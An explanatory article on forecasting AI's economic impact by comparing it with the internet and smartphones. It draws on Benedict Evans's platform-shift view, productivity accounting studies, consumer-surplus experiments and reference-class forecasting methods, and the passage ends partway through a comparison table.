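# Forecasting AI's economic impact by comparing it with the internet and smartphones

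## What it means to say AI is as big as the internet

Nobody can yet observe the full economic effect of artificial intelligence (AI), so forecasters often compare it with a technology whose effects have already been observed, such as the internet, the smartphone or electricity. They make a same-size claim, which predicts that the new technology's effect will roughly equal that of a named earlier one. Such a claim is easy to understand but hard to check, because the size of an effect can refer to several different quantities.

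Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI "the biggest thing since the iPhone" in Farnam Street's podcast transcript *Benedict Evans*, then adds that it is "only" that. He expects a platform shift, meaning a change in the kind of computing the technology industry builds its products around, like the moves from PCs to the web and then to smartphones. In his base case, new products will centre on AI for 10 or 15 years, jobs and productivity will respond much as they did to the earlier shifts, and after that AI will be ordinary software. In a mid-2026 interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, he made a slightly different comparison, ranking AI level with the internet or mobile and no higher. This implies a range of possible sizes for AI, since the internet and the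 smartphone may not have been equally big.

### The larger comparisons

Evans calls himself a centrist because many people compare AI to something bigger than the internet, such as computing in general, electricity or the industrial revolution.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Evans's former firm, says the fair comparisons for AI are the microprocessor, the steam engine and electricity, as quoted in TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen*, a summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* (2026). His list covers every comparison that Evans thinks is too big: computing, the industrial revolution and electricity.

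Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes further. In June, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he told an event that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, ten times faster. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he meant a decade instead of a century. Taken literally, ten times the effect in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the effect per year. But Hassabis is describing a system that he says still needs several major advances, while Evans is describing the technology that companies are deploying now. They could both be right about the technology they describe, but they disagree about whether today's technology will become AGI within the forecast period.

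Evans expects AI to be smaller than electricity because, in Farnam Street's summary, platform shifts come every 10 to 15 years and then become just software. The four earlier platforms (mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones) are decent evidence of what the next platform will be like, but weaker evidence that AI is the next platform and not something else. Evans has partly conceded this. In *AI eats the world* (November 2025), he asked whether AI was "another platform shift, or more?" and pointed to one real difference. With PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the following year, but with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they do not. It seemed to him enough for AI to be "only" as big as mobile or the internet.

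Six months later, his view of AI's size had barely changed. In a new deck, also titled *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) still places AI fifth in the same line of platforms. He dropped the slide about unknown limits, reminded younger listeners that every earlier platform had also looked totally different, and closed with the advice to "presume radical uncertainty". But spending had risen sharply. His November 2025 deck put that year's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and networks) at about $400 billion for the four biggest spenders. By May 2026 they planned to spend $700 billion that year. His next deck, which Evans lists in *Presentations* as *AI Questions*, came out in November 2026, so the comparison here covers his view only up to the middle of that year.

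Evans also keeps the claim loose on purpose. In a transcript of *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, he calls it unproductive to argue over whether AI is 20% or 100% bigger than the internet. A retailer deciding whether to take AI seriously doesn't need that precision, but a lender to a data-centre builder does, because the difference may decide whether the loan gets repaid.

### Four things that could be the same size

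If Evans is right that AI matches the internet, it could do so in the number of users, the output it adds to the economy, the investment it attracts, or how much it changes which companies lead.

The number of users is the easiest measure, and by it AI approached the size of the internet very quickly. By May 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, its chatbot. Evans points out that the internet itself partly explains this speed, because these people already had devices and connections. The number of users is a poor measure of intensity of use, meaning how often adopters use a technology and for how much of their work. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay. Evans infers from message totals posted by users that at least 80% of them sent fewer than 1,000 prompts in 2025, or under three a day.

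Most economists would define a technology's size as the output it adds, which can be large even when a count of users would show nothing. Grocery barcodes, introduced in 1974, and databases together let American supermarkets manage about five times as many products, Evans notes, but no shopper would have reported using barcodes.

Investment in AI has already overtaken investment in telecoms, the industry that carries the internet's traffic. Evans compares the $700 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 with about $300 billion a year for telecoms worldwide and about $1 trillion for oil and gas. The $700 billion covers the companies' spending for all purposes, so it somewhat overstates spending on AI. It also reflects what executives expect and fear. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that the risk of under-investing is "significantly greater" than that of over-investing,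 and a company that reasons this way will spend heavily even if the chance of a big market is modest.

Evans talks most about how the leading companies change. Microsoft supplied the operating system for most of the world's computers until smartphones became the computers that most people bought, and its share of the total collapsed. He also says the first company was not the eventual winner in PCs, browsers, search, social networks or smartphones.

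Mobile networks show how far these measures can diverge. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, Evans says that mobile data traffic is 1,500 to 2,000 times what it was in 2010, and that operators take in about a trillion dollars a year and invest about $200 billion of it, yet their share prices are about where they were 25 years ago. Other companies built the products that people wanted the data for and kept the profit. Value capture is economists' term for the part of a technology's benefit that its makers and investors keep. An investor who correctly predicted in 2000 how big the mobile internet would become, and bought shares in the network operators for that reason, would have gained little.

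### Terms for measuring output

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the textbook example. Evans describes AI as a new general-purpose technology but denies that it is as big as electricity. These claims are consistent because general-purpose technologies can differ in size.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It mostly misses consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For the 95% of ChatGPT users who pay nothing, that is all of the value. GDP does include investment, so a new data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built, minus the value of any imported chips, whether or not anyone later uses it. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise GDP before AI has made any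 workers more productive.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it rises when an economy gets more out of the same hours and the same machines. A standard approximation links the two:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

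If capital's share is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% a year and total factor productivity grows by 0.5%, then labour productivity grows by 1.5%. Two thirds of that growth, or 1% a year, comes from having more equipment (a third of 3%). Forecasters who agree about the facts can therefore differ by a factor of three on "productivity" growth if some mean labour productivity and others mean total factor productivity.

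People also confuse percentages with percentage points. If productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2% a year, it has risen by half a percentage point, or 33%. A 0.5% rise would take it from 1.5% to 1.5075%, a change too small to detect.

The distinction that matters most financially is between a level effect, a one-time, permanent rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, and a lasting growth effect, which raises the growth rate permanently. An economy that produces 100 today and grows by 2% a year without AI would reach 121.9 in year 10 and 181.1 in year 30.

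- Level effect: AI adds 5% to output over the first ten years and nothing more after that. Output is 128.0 in year 10 and 190.2 in year 30.
- Lasting growth effect: AI raises growth to 2.5% a year permanently. Output is 128.0 in year 10 and 209.8 in year 30.

The two economies are indistinguishable for the first ten years, so a forecaster with a decade of good data could not tell which one is real. By year 30, AI has added 5% to one and almost 16% to the other. Anyone who claims that AI is as big as the internet has to assume one of these paths, even if they don't say which. Evans's version, in which AI becomes ordinary software until another platform replaces it, reads most naturally as a level effect.

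### The internet and the smartphone in dates

Later comparisons need a common calendar. How much either technology added to output is a separate matter of measurement.

| Stage | Commercial internet | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions | 1991: Tim Berners-Lee opens the World Wide Web to the public | 1994: IBM sells the Simon; 1999: NTT DoCoMo starts i-mode, a mobile internet service, in Japan |
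| Product that wins over the public | 1993: Mosaic, a graphical web browser | 2007: Apple's iPhone |
| Door opens to other companies | 1995: the US government retires its backbone network and leaves the traffic to commercial carriers | 2008: Apple opens the App Store; the first Android phone goes on sale |
| Later giants start up | 1995: Amazon's shop opens; 1998: Google | 2009: WhatsApp; 2010: Uber's first rides |
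| Half of American adults | About 2000 | About 2013 |
| Financial crash | March 2000 to October 2002: technology shares collapse | None of comparable size |

The table makes both histories look tidier than they were. Evans lists what informed people took seriously at the time: AOL, Yahoo, Netscape and web portals for the internet, and i-mode, Nokia and RIM (the maker of the BlackBerry) for the mobile internet. The two columns are also not independent cases, because smartphones ran on the internet, and some of what people credit to the phone comes from being able to use the web away from a desk.

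Evans likes to say that AI is in its 1997, meaning that it is exciting but mostly doesn't work yet, and the important products haven't been built. That may be a fair description of the mood, but its accuracy as a date depends on the starting point. About three years and seven months passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the middle of 2026. The same interval after the first full release of Mosaic in April 1993 ends in late 1996. If the starting point is instead the end of the government backbone in April 1995, the interval ends in late 1998, some sixteen months before the crash began. Anyone who uses the internet's timeline to predict a turning point in AI therefore has to justify their choice of starting date.

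### From a size to an investment forecast

To turn the claim that AI is as big as the internet into a usable forecast, a forecaster has to specify the size and then estimate four things that the size does not determine: how many people and firms will adopt AI by a given date, how much more productive it will make them, how much of that gain AI sellers will collect as revenue, and how much investment that revenue can support.

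In the economy of 100, a technology of the same size can support different amounts of investment. Suppose full adoption of AI is worth 5% of output. If half the economy has adopted it, the gain is 2.5. If sellers collect a fifth of that gain, their revenue is 0.5, and if they can spend half their revenue on chips and buildings, the economy supports AI investment of 0.25 a year. If adoption instead reaches 80% and the sellers' share 40%, revenue rises to 1.6 and supportable investment to 0.8, more than three times as much. All of these inputs are invented for illustration.

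Evans's own writing suggests which assumptions are weakest. On adoption, Evans (2026) argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that cheap code does not remove the slow part of changing a company. People often don't notice that a machine could do a task. When they do, the task may involve 50 or 500 people in five departments, and changing it takes a purchasing decision and an 18-month sales process. This also affects the productivity step, because a firm that buys AI but keeps its old way of working will count as an adopter and gain little.

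On revenue, he thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable infrastructure, as mobile data did, whose sellers have little power over prices. He expects most of the profit to go to companies that build products on top of the models. He presents this view as provisional, and if it is wrong and one or two laboratories keep a lasting lead, the model sellers' share could be several times higher without AI being any bigger.

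Companies order chips and put up buildings years before the revenue arrives, so they invest on a guess about all the earlier steps in the reasoning at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described the very worst case as having "pre-built for a couple of years". That holds if demand arrives a little late. But if sellers capture only a fifth of the gain when the builders had counted on two fifths, waiting will not help the builders.

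## Measuring how big the internet and smartphones were

The internet and the smartphone are old enough that economists have measured their effects, but the estimates vary widely. Most studies begin with labour productivity.

### The productivity surge

US labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year in 1984–1995, 2.2% in 1996–2007 and 1.0% in 2008–2017, according to figures that *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses as a template for AI. The commercial internet spread during the second period and the smartphone during the third. The changes in growth between periods don't isolate the effect of either technology, because they reflect everything that happened to the economy, including the financial crisis of 2008. Attributing them entirely to the two technologies would imply that the internet added 0.8 percentage points to annual growth and that smartphones subtracted 1.2, which is implausible.

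Twelve years of growth at 2.2% raised output per hour about 10% above where steady 1.4% growth would have put it. Growth of 1.0% over the next ten years erased more than two fifths of that lead, leaving output per hour less than 6% above the 1.4% path by 2017. An analyst who credits the internet with permanently raising output per hour by the full 10% has to attribute the later shortfall to something else.

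The size of the surge also depends on which years and sectors are counted. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) ends the fast period in 2004 and leaves out farms and government. By this measure, productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1974–1994 to 2.8% in 1995–2004, a surge of 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.8.

### Separating the making of IT from its use

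Economists use growth accounting to find out how much of the surge came from information technology (IT). They start from the formula that links labour productivity to total factor productivity and capital per hour, usually add a term for workers' skills, and then split both main terms into IT and non-IT parts.

The gain from using IT is measured in the capital term. Computers, software and communications equipment are counted separately, and each contributes its share of national income multiplied by the growth in that kind of capital per hour worked. If computers earn 3% of national income and computing capital per hour grows by 20% a year, using computers adds 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The income share is used as an estimate of how strongly output responds to more computers, which assumes that competitive firms keep buying them until the last one adds just enough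 output to cover its cost. If computers add more to output than they earn, the excess is counted in total factor productivity.

Economists measure the gain from making IT as part of total factor productivity. They estimate how fast the industries that make chips, computers, software and communications equipment are becoming more efficient, and weight each industry by its sales relative to the value added of the whole economy. They infer the efficiency gains from prices. If the price of a chip falls by 30% while the chipmaker's costs for labour and materials stay flat, the chipmaker is probably getting far more chips out of the same inputs. It could also be accepting a thinner profit margin, which happened to some extent in the late 1990s.

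Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) applied this method to American businesses outside farming in *Explaining a Productive Decade*. The table gives their results in percentage points a year. The row for everything else is what remains after subtracting the two IT rows.

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| Using IT | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
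| Making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Everything else | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.74 |
| Communications equipment alone (already in the IT rows) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

IT's contribution rose by 1.10 points in the late 1990s, slightly more than the whole speed-up of 1.04 points. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, had earlier credited IT with about two thirds of the speed-up, but they compared the late 1990s with the early 1990s and counted only computers when measuring the contribution from producing IT. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh reached much the same conclusion using a broader definition of the economy that includes the services people get from their own homes and durable goods. Stiroh worked on both teams, so the agreement is a little less impressive than it looks.

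After 2000, IT's contribution fell by 0.72 points, yet productivity grew faster, mainly because total factor productivity rose outside the IT industries. One explanation is that firms had bought the equipment in the late 1990s and needed several years to learn how to use it, as one would expect with a general-purpose technology. Another is that managers cut costs after the crash. Oliner and colleagues found some evidence for cost-cutting. The industries whose profits fell most sharply up to 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years. Across industries, IT capital was associated with faster productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. When they also counted investment in things like new business processes, which official figures mostly leave out, productivity growth was higher in the late 1990s and lower after 2000, so more of the gain fell in the years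 of heavy IT spending.

### How much of this was the internet?

None of these studies counts the internet as a separate category. Growth accounting sorts equipment by type, regardless of why it was bought, so a server that runs a website and one that runs a payroll both count as computer hardware.

The narrowest measure of the internet's contribution is communications equipment, which supplied 0.08 points of the 1.04-point speed-up in the late 1990s. This figure includes some equipment that carried ordinary phone calls, but it leaves out the computers and programs people bought to get online. The widest measure is all of IT, which clearly includes too much. Faster progress in making semiconductors alone supplied 0.36 points of the speed-up, and chips would have improved without the web, though perhaps with fewer buyers.

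These two candidates give a rough range. IT added 1.10 percentage points a year more to growth in output per hour in the five years after 1995 than it had in 1973–95, and 0.38 points a year more in the next six. This made output per hour about 8% higher by 2006. The same calculation for communications equipment gives about 1%. The internet's contribution through making and using equipment probably lies between these figures, but the accounts don't show where. Gains from reorganising other industries are additional. For instance, IT allowed firms in retail and wholesale trade to rearrange whole supply chains, and the benefit appears as total factor productivity in those industries. Some of that benefit came from barcodes and databases that didn't depend on the internet.

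A forecaster who takes the entire surge as the internet's effect is therefore really comparing AI with computers, software, chips and the internet together.

### The size of the digital and mobile sectors

Another approach is to add up the industries that sell the technology. Statisticians measure an industry by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Across all industries, value added sums to GDP.

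The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has published a separate account of the digital economy. BEA (2019) counted only goods and services that were primarily digital and put them at 5.9% of GDP in 1997 and 6.9%, or $1.35 trillion, in 2017. The share rose by only one percentage point in the twenty years when the internet became part of daily life, even though the sector grew by 9.9% a year after adjusting for prices, against 2.3% for the whole economy. The share rose so little because the prices of digital products fell by roughly 6% a year relative to everything else. Value added in current dollars therefore captures little of a technology's growth when buyers get far more of it for about the same money.

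The definition changes the estimate even more. BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) covers hardware and software, online retail and wholesale trade, paid services such as cloud computing and telecoms, and some federal agencies. In 2022 software was the largest item, at 24% of the total, followed by telecoms at 18% and online trade between businesses at 16%. Much of that software would exist without the internet. A study for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, uses a broader definition that includes advertising and content creation. Its estimate for 2024 is $4.9 trillion, or 18% of GDP, according to ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026). That is seven years later than the 6.9% figure, but the share had been rising slowly, so most of the gap must come from the definition.

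For mobile technology, the usual source is the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. GSMA's *MWC26 Barcelona opens with call to complete 5G, rise to AI challenges* (2026) puts mobile's economic value at $7.6 trillion in 2025, or 6.4% of world GDP. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Forecast*, an estimated $4.8 trillion of this comes from mobile technology making its users more productive. The mobile industry itself, including operators, device makers and app developers, contributes just under $2 trillion, which is less than 2% of world GDP. The previous edition, GSMA Intelligence's *The Mobile Economy 2025* (2025), gave a total of $6.5 trillion. Changes in phone use can't easily explain a 17% rise in one year, so changes in the estimate probably account for part of it. Both totals also cover all mobile technology, so they overstate the smartphone's contribution.

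Even a perfect measure of a sector's size would not show how much it contributed to growth. Makers of computers and electronics accounted for only about 1.5% of US value added between 1997 and 2024, but their productivity rose so quickly that they contributed more than a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity (0.17 of 0.65 percentage points a year; BEA 2026). Retail trade contributed the second most, 0.10 points, partly by using the computers those manufacturers made.

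A sector can also grow without making the economy larger. When an advertiser moves its budget from a newspaper to a search engine, the digital sector gains and the newspaper industry loses. If the digital sector vanished, its workers and capital would eventually produce something else, so GDP would fall by less than the sector's size unless other industries depended on it. Many do, so the sector's share of GDP can overstate or understate its contribution to the economy. A forecast of AI companies' share of GDP has the same weakness.

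### What people would want in return for giving it up

Productivity and value added both leave out most of the benefit people get from free services. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure this benefit, known as consumer surplus, by offering people money to give up the services.

In their main survey, the researchers asked American internet users one question each: would you rather keep a type of service, such as all search engines, or give it up for a year in return for a stated sum? They varied the sum from person to person and collected about 500 answers at each price, nearly 65,000 in total. The median valuation is the sum at which half of people accept the offer. In 2017 it was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps, $1,173 for video, $322 for social media and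 $155 for messaging.

All eight categories in the survey add up to about $32,000 per user, or roughly three quarters of the average American's disposable income at the time. The survey's choices were hypothetical, so a respondent could turn down $10,000 for email without actually losing the money. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with real payments. They carried out the choices of one in every 200 participating Facebook users and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $48 to do this in 2016 and $38 in 2017, although the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the value had fallen.

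The real payments show that people place a substantial value on a free service, but they don't confirm the much larger sums for search and email, which the researchers never tested with real payments. A different experiment in the same study casts doubt on those sums. The researchers asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing various services with pay cuts of various sizes. Losing all search engines for a year ranked between earning $500 less and earning $1,000 less. By this method, a year of search is worth at most $1,000, around a seventeenth of the first method's estimate.

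Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the two methods rank services in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, and that people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Both points are fair, but a high correlation doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. A claim that two technologies are the same size depends on those amounts, which differ between the methods by a factor of at least seventeen.

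Several other problems affect both methods:

- Some people value search and email because they need them at work. Their wages already reflect part of that value, so adding it to GDP would count it twice.
- The value of a network depends on who else uses it. European students in a laboratory experiment wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, while the American survey valued all messaging services at $155 for a year. The students said that they organised their lives through WhatsApp.
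- People may pay a high price to keep something that harms them or that they cannot easily leave. The researchers acknowledge this, and it probably matters most for social media.
- GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from older products too. In the ranking experiment, going without toilets at home for a year was worse than losing $20,000 in pay, and it was worse than losing the entire internet.

It makes little sense to compare the internet's consumer surplus with another technology's contribution to GDP, because the other technology would also look much bigger with its consumer surplus included. Forecasters can compare the consumer surplus of the internet and the smartphone, since the ranking experiment covered both. Losing all internet access ranked between pay cuts of $1,000 and $5,000, and losing a smartphone ranked between pay cuts of $500 and $1,000. The two values partly count the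 same benefits, because much of what people do with a smartphone needs the internet, and someone who loses a phone may still have a laptop.

Other economists have estimated the internet's consumer surplus from people's behaviour. Some looked at how many households buy broadband at different prices. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow looked at how much time people spend online, reasoning that they must value it at least as much as whatever else they could do with those hours. Syverson updated these studies to 2015 and got results ranging from $17 billion a year (0.1% of US GDP) for one of the broadband studies to $990 billion (5.5%) for the time-based one.

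### Why the smartphone's decade looks so weak

Half of American adults had smartphones by around 2013. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reports that output per hour at US businesses outside farming grew by just 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017. Skeptics argued that the statistics were wrong. Free apps add almost nothing to GDP, and they can reduce it when people stop buying CDs and encyclopaedias. Official price indexes may also fail to capture how much better each new device is. If so, prices have fallen faster and output has grown faster than the official figures show.

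This suspicion is reasonable, but it has to account for a lot of missing output. Syverson calculated that if productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its previous rate, US GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15%) higher, or $8,400 per person. He later raised these estimates to about $3 trillion and $9,200 per person.

He then reasoned that if the missing output came from digital products, countries that used or made more of them should have had bigger slowdowns. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries for which he had data, but the size of the slowdown was not clearly related to how many households had broadband or how large the country's IT sector was. He also calculated that, to account for the missing output, American digital industries would have had to create unmeasured value equal to five times their measured growth since 2004, and their prices would have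 had to fall by about 65% instead of 15%.

Another test used the national accounts. If companies were paying workers to make things they gave away, total income would exceed total measured output, and wages would make up the excess. Income did exceed output after 2004, but the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while labour's share of income fell.

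Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) argued in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that mismeasurement can explain a productivity slowdown only if it got worse, and economists were already complaining about it in the 1990s. They corrected the official figures for computers, software, internet quality, online shopping and several other things. The corrections raised growth after 2004, but they raised it more in 1995–2004, when the United States still made much more of its own computer hardware, so the slowdown became slightly larger. It also appeared in industries such as retail and manufacturing, whose output statisticians measure relatively well.

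Byrne and colleagues say that GDP rightly excludes most of the value of free services. A person who watches videos on a phone combines a device, a data plan and free time to produce something enjoyable, much as a parent does by playing football with a child. This makes people better off, but it does not mean that businesses produce more per hour than the statistics show.

Later experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues weaken one of Syverson's arguments. He had noted that even the largest estimate of the internet's consumer surplus covered less than a third of the missing output. The experiments' total of $32,000 per user would cover all of it several times over. But about four fifths of that total is for search and email, which Americans were already using in 2004. Maps, video, social media, messaging and music together come to about $5,500 per user, well short of the missing $8,400 per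 person even if all their value were new. This comparison isn't decisive, because search improved after 2004 and more people went online. With the lower values from the ranking experiment, though, the smartphone's whole benefit is at most $1,000 per user, far too little to account for the missing output.

The critics of the mismeasurement argument have the better case on the slowdown, though its proponents are right that the smartphone gave people a lot that GDP does not record. Office workers already had computers and the internet before 2007, so the phone changed their leisure more than their output per hour. American factories also made less and less computer hardware, so the gains from making it counted for less in American productivity. Without smartphones, growth in 2008–2017 might have been even lower than 1.0%, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

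### The internet and the smartphone side by side

Someone who says that AI will be as big as the smartphone could therefore mean that it will cause no visible change in GDP growth. They could also mean that losing it would be about as bad for a typical user as a pay cut of $500 to $1,000 a year. If that held for 250 million American adults, the benefit would be worth $125 billion to $250 billion a year, or about 0.6% to 1.3% of 2017 GDP, and GDP would include very little of it.

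The table's rows cover different years and places, and they overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Yardstick | Internet | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in US productivity growth from the previous period, from all causes | +0.8 points a year (1996–2007) | −1.2 points a year (2008–2017) |
| Extra US output per hour by 2006, from growth accounting | About 1% (communications equipment only) to 8% (all IT) | No separate estimate |
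| Value added by the sector | 6.9% of US GDP in 2017 (BEA); 18% in 2024 on a wider definition (ITIF) | Under 2% of world GDP in 2025 for the whole mobile industry; 6.4% with estimated benefits to users' productivity (GSMA) |
| Pay cut that users rank with losing it for a year | $1,000 to $5,000 | $500 to $1,000 |
| Total US consumer surplus per year | $17 billion to $990 billion in 2015 (Syverson) | $125 billion to $250 billion (illustrative, from the row above) |

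## Choosing which earlier technologies to compare with AI

The internet may have raised American output per hour by anywhere from 1% to 8%, while the smartphone had no visible effect on it. A forecast for AI based on the internet will therefore be very different from one based on the smartphone. Forecasting researchers have developed procedures for choosing comparisons and have tested some of them.

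### Starting from a class of past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that experts rely too much on what they know about the case in front of them and too little on how similar cases turned out. They proposed a correction in five steps, using the example of a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book:

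1. Choose a class of similar books whose sales are known.
2. Find the average for the class, say 4,000 copies, and how widely sales vary.
3. Ask an expert who knows the book for an estimate, say 12,000 copies.
4. Estimate how well such experts predict sales. If the expert could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.
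5. Move the estimate towards the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose the technologies in a class raised output by 3% on average, an analyst who has studied AI expects 10%, and analysts making this kind of prediction score 0.3. The corrected estimate is 3 + 0.3 × (10 − 3), or 5.1%. All three inputs are invented, and the score is the hardest to estimate because few analysts have kept a record of such predictions.

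*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman saw the problem in his own work. His team was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known the record but hadn't used it in his own estimate.

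Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a method for planners. On average, rail projects in his data cost 44.7% more than forecast and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers. None of the several hundred transport forecasts he reviewed had started from a reference class. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) later tested the method on the cost and duration of real projects, and it forecast both more accurately than the usual methods did.

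This is good evidence for railways, which have many close precedents, but AI has few. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology and that the method may miss outcomes unlike any precedent. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000.

They also suggested getting around this difficulty by predicting a different quantity. The costs of development projects in unrelated industries have little in common, but analysts can compare how far the projects went over budget. An analyst who can't find technologies similar to AI can still measure by what percentage earlier forecasts for new technologies were too high or too low.

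### Rating several comparisons

A forecaster with only a handful of precedents can compare them one by one. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure for this in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. An administrator writes a short description of the case and recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles the present one and how it differs, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The administrator then uses a rule fixed in advance to derive the forecast, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

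A structured search for comparisons helps because people tend to stop looking once they find one that supports what they already think. When American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the example of Milford Haven in Wales and looked no further. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

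Green and Armstrong tested forecasting methods on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised those that experts might have recognised. Experts using their own judgement chose the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the experts thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

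A more detailed breakdown in Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper complicates the case for using several comparisons. Forecasts were right 56% of the time when the expert had offered two or more analogies and 38% when the expert had offered one, but each forecast used only the top-rated analogy. When all the analogies were pooled instead, accuracy was 39% or 40%. The benefit may have come from searching widely before choosing, or the experts who knew more cases may have understood the subject better. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) later reported a smaller gain over unaided judgement, of 8.4%.

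An experiment with consumer electronics is closer to the problem of forecasting AI's impact, because it involved predicting quantities instead of choosing from a list of outcomes. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, used the sales histories of 23 older products, such as video recorders and fax machines, to forecast American sales of 21 newer ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. Averaging several older products worked better than relying on the most similar one, probably because the quirks of each product's history partly cancelled out. Using more than five or six added little accuracy. The errors were large with every method, so a forecaster who averages five technologies should still expect large errors, though smaller ones than from relying on a single technology.

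### Missing failures and convenient classes

All four of the earlier platforms in Evans's list succeeded. A list like this can show how big platform shifts tend to be, but not how often an expected shift actually happens.

Several technologies that were expected to become the next major platform didn't. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 and renamed itself Meta in 2021, betting that virtual reality and a shared virtual world called the metaverse would follow the smartphone. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, smart glasses and "web3", a proposed version of the internet built on blockchains, also had backers who expected a new platform. Some of these products sold well, but none replaced the smartphone as the platform the industry builds around. Evans does list failures within the successful platforms, such as Pointcast, which sent news to idle computer screens, and WAP,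 an early way of putting web pages on phones.

Including failed platforms in the comparison can change a forecast a lot. Suppose four successful platforms each raised output by 4%. If the comparison also includes three failed platforms that added nothing, the average across all seven falls to about 2.3%.

However, AI has already passed the point at which most of these candidates failed. Virtual reality never had anything close to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. It would be fairer to compare AI with all technologies that reached mass use, whether or not they changed the economy. These include the smartphone, so AI's economic impact could still be disappointing.

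Failures can also drop out of a class without anyone intending it. Goodwin and colleagues excluded older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, along with those whose sales didn't fit their model. They had sound statistical reasons, but the five-year minimum would remove a product that failed and left the market after three years.

A forecaster can also choose the reference class that gives the desired answer. A company raising money for data centres can pick electricity, and an investor betting against its shares can pick the smartphone. Flyvbjerg says that a reference class bypasses both wishful thinking and deliberate exaggeration, which is mostly true, but only once the forecaster has settled on the class. Even an honest analyst will tend to choose comparisons that are recent and easy to remember, as Goodwin and colleagues note, and for anyone who has worked in technology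 since the 1990s, those include the internet and the smartphone.

No rule fully determines which technologies belong in the comparison class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a class a matter of "both art and science". Kahneman and Tversky note that a broad class has more cases but they are less alike, while a narrow one may have too few to show the full range of outcomes. A forecaster can at least write down the rule for including a technology before looking up the outcomes, then repeat the forecast with a class that a critic would choose. If the forecast changes from 1% to 8%, the forecaster should report both numbers.

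### AI beside the internet and the smartphone

Comparing features shows which parts of an earlier technology's history are likely to carry over to AI.

| Feature | Commercial internet | Smartphone | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
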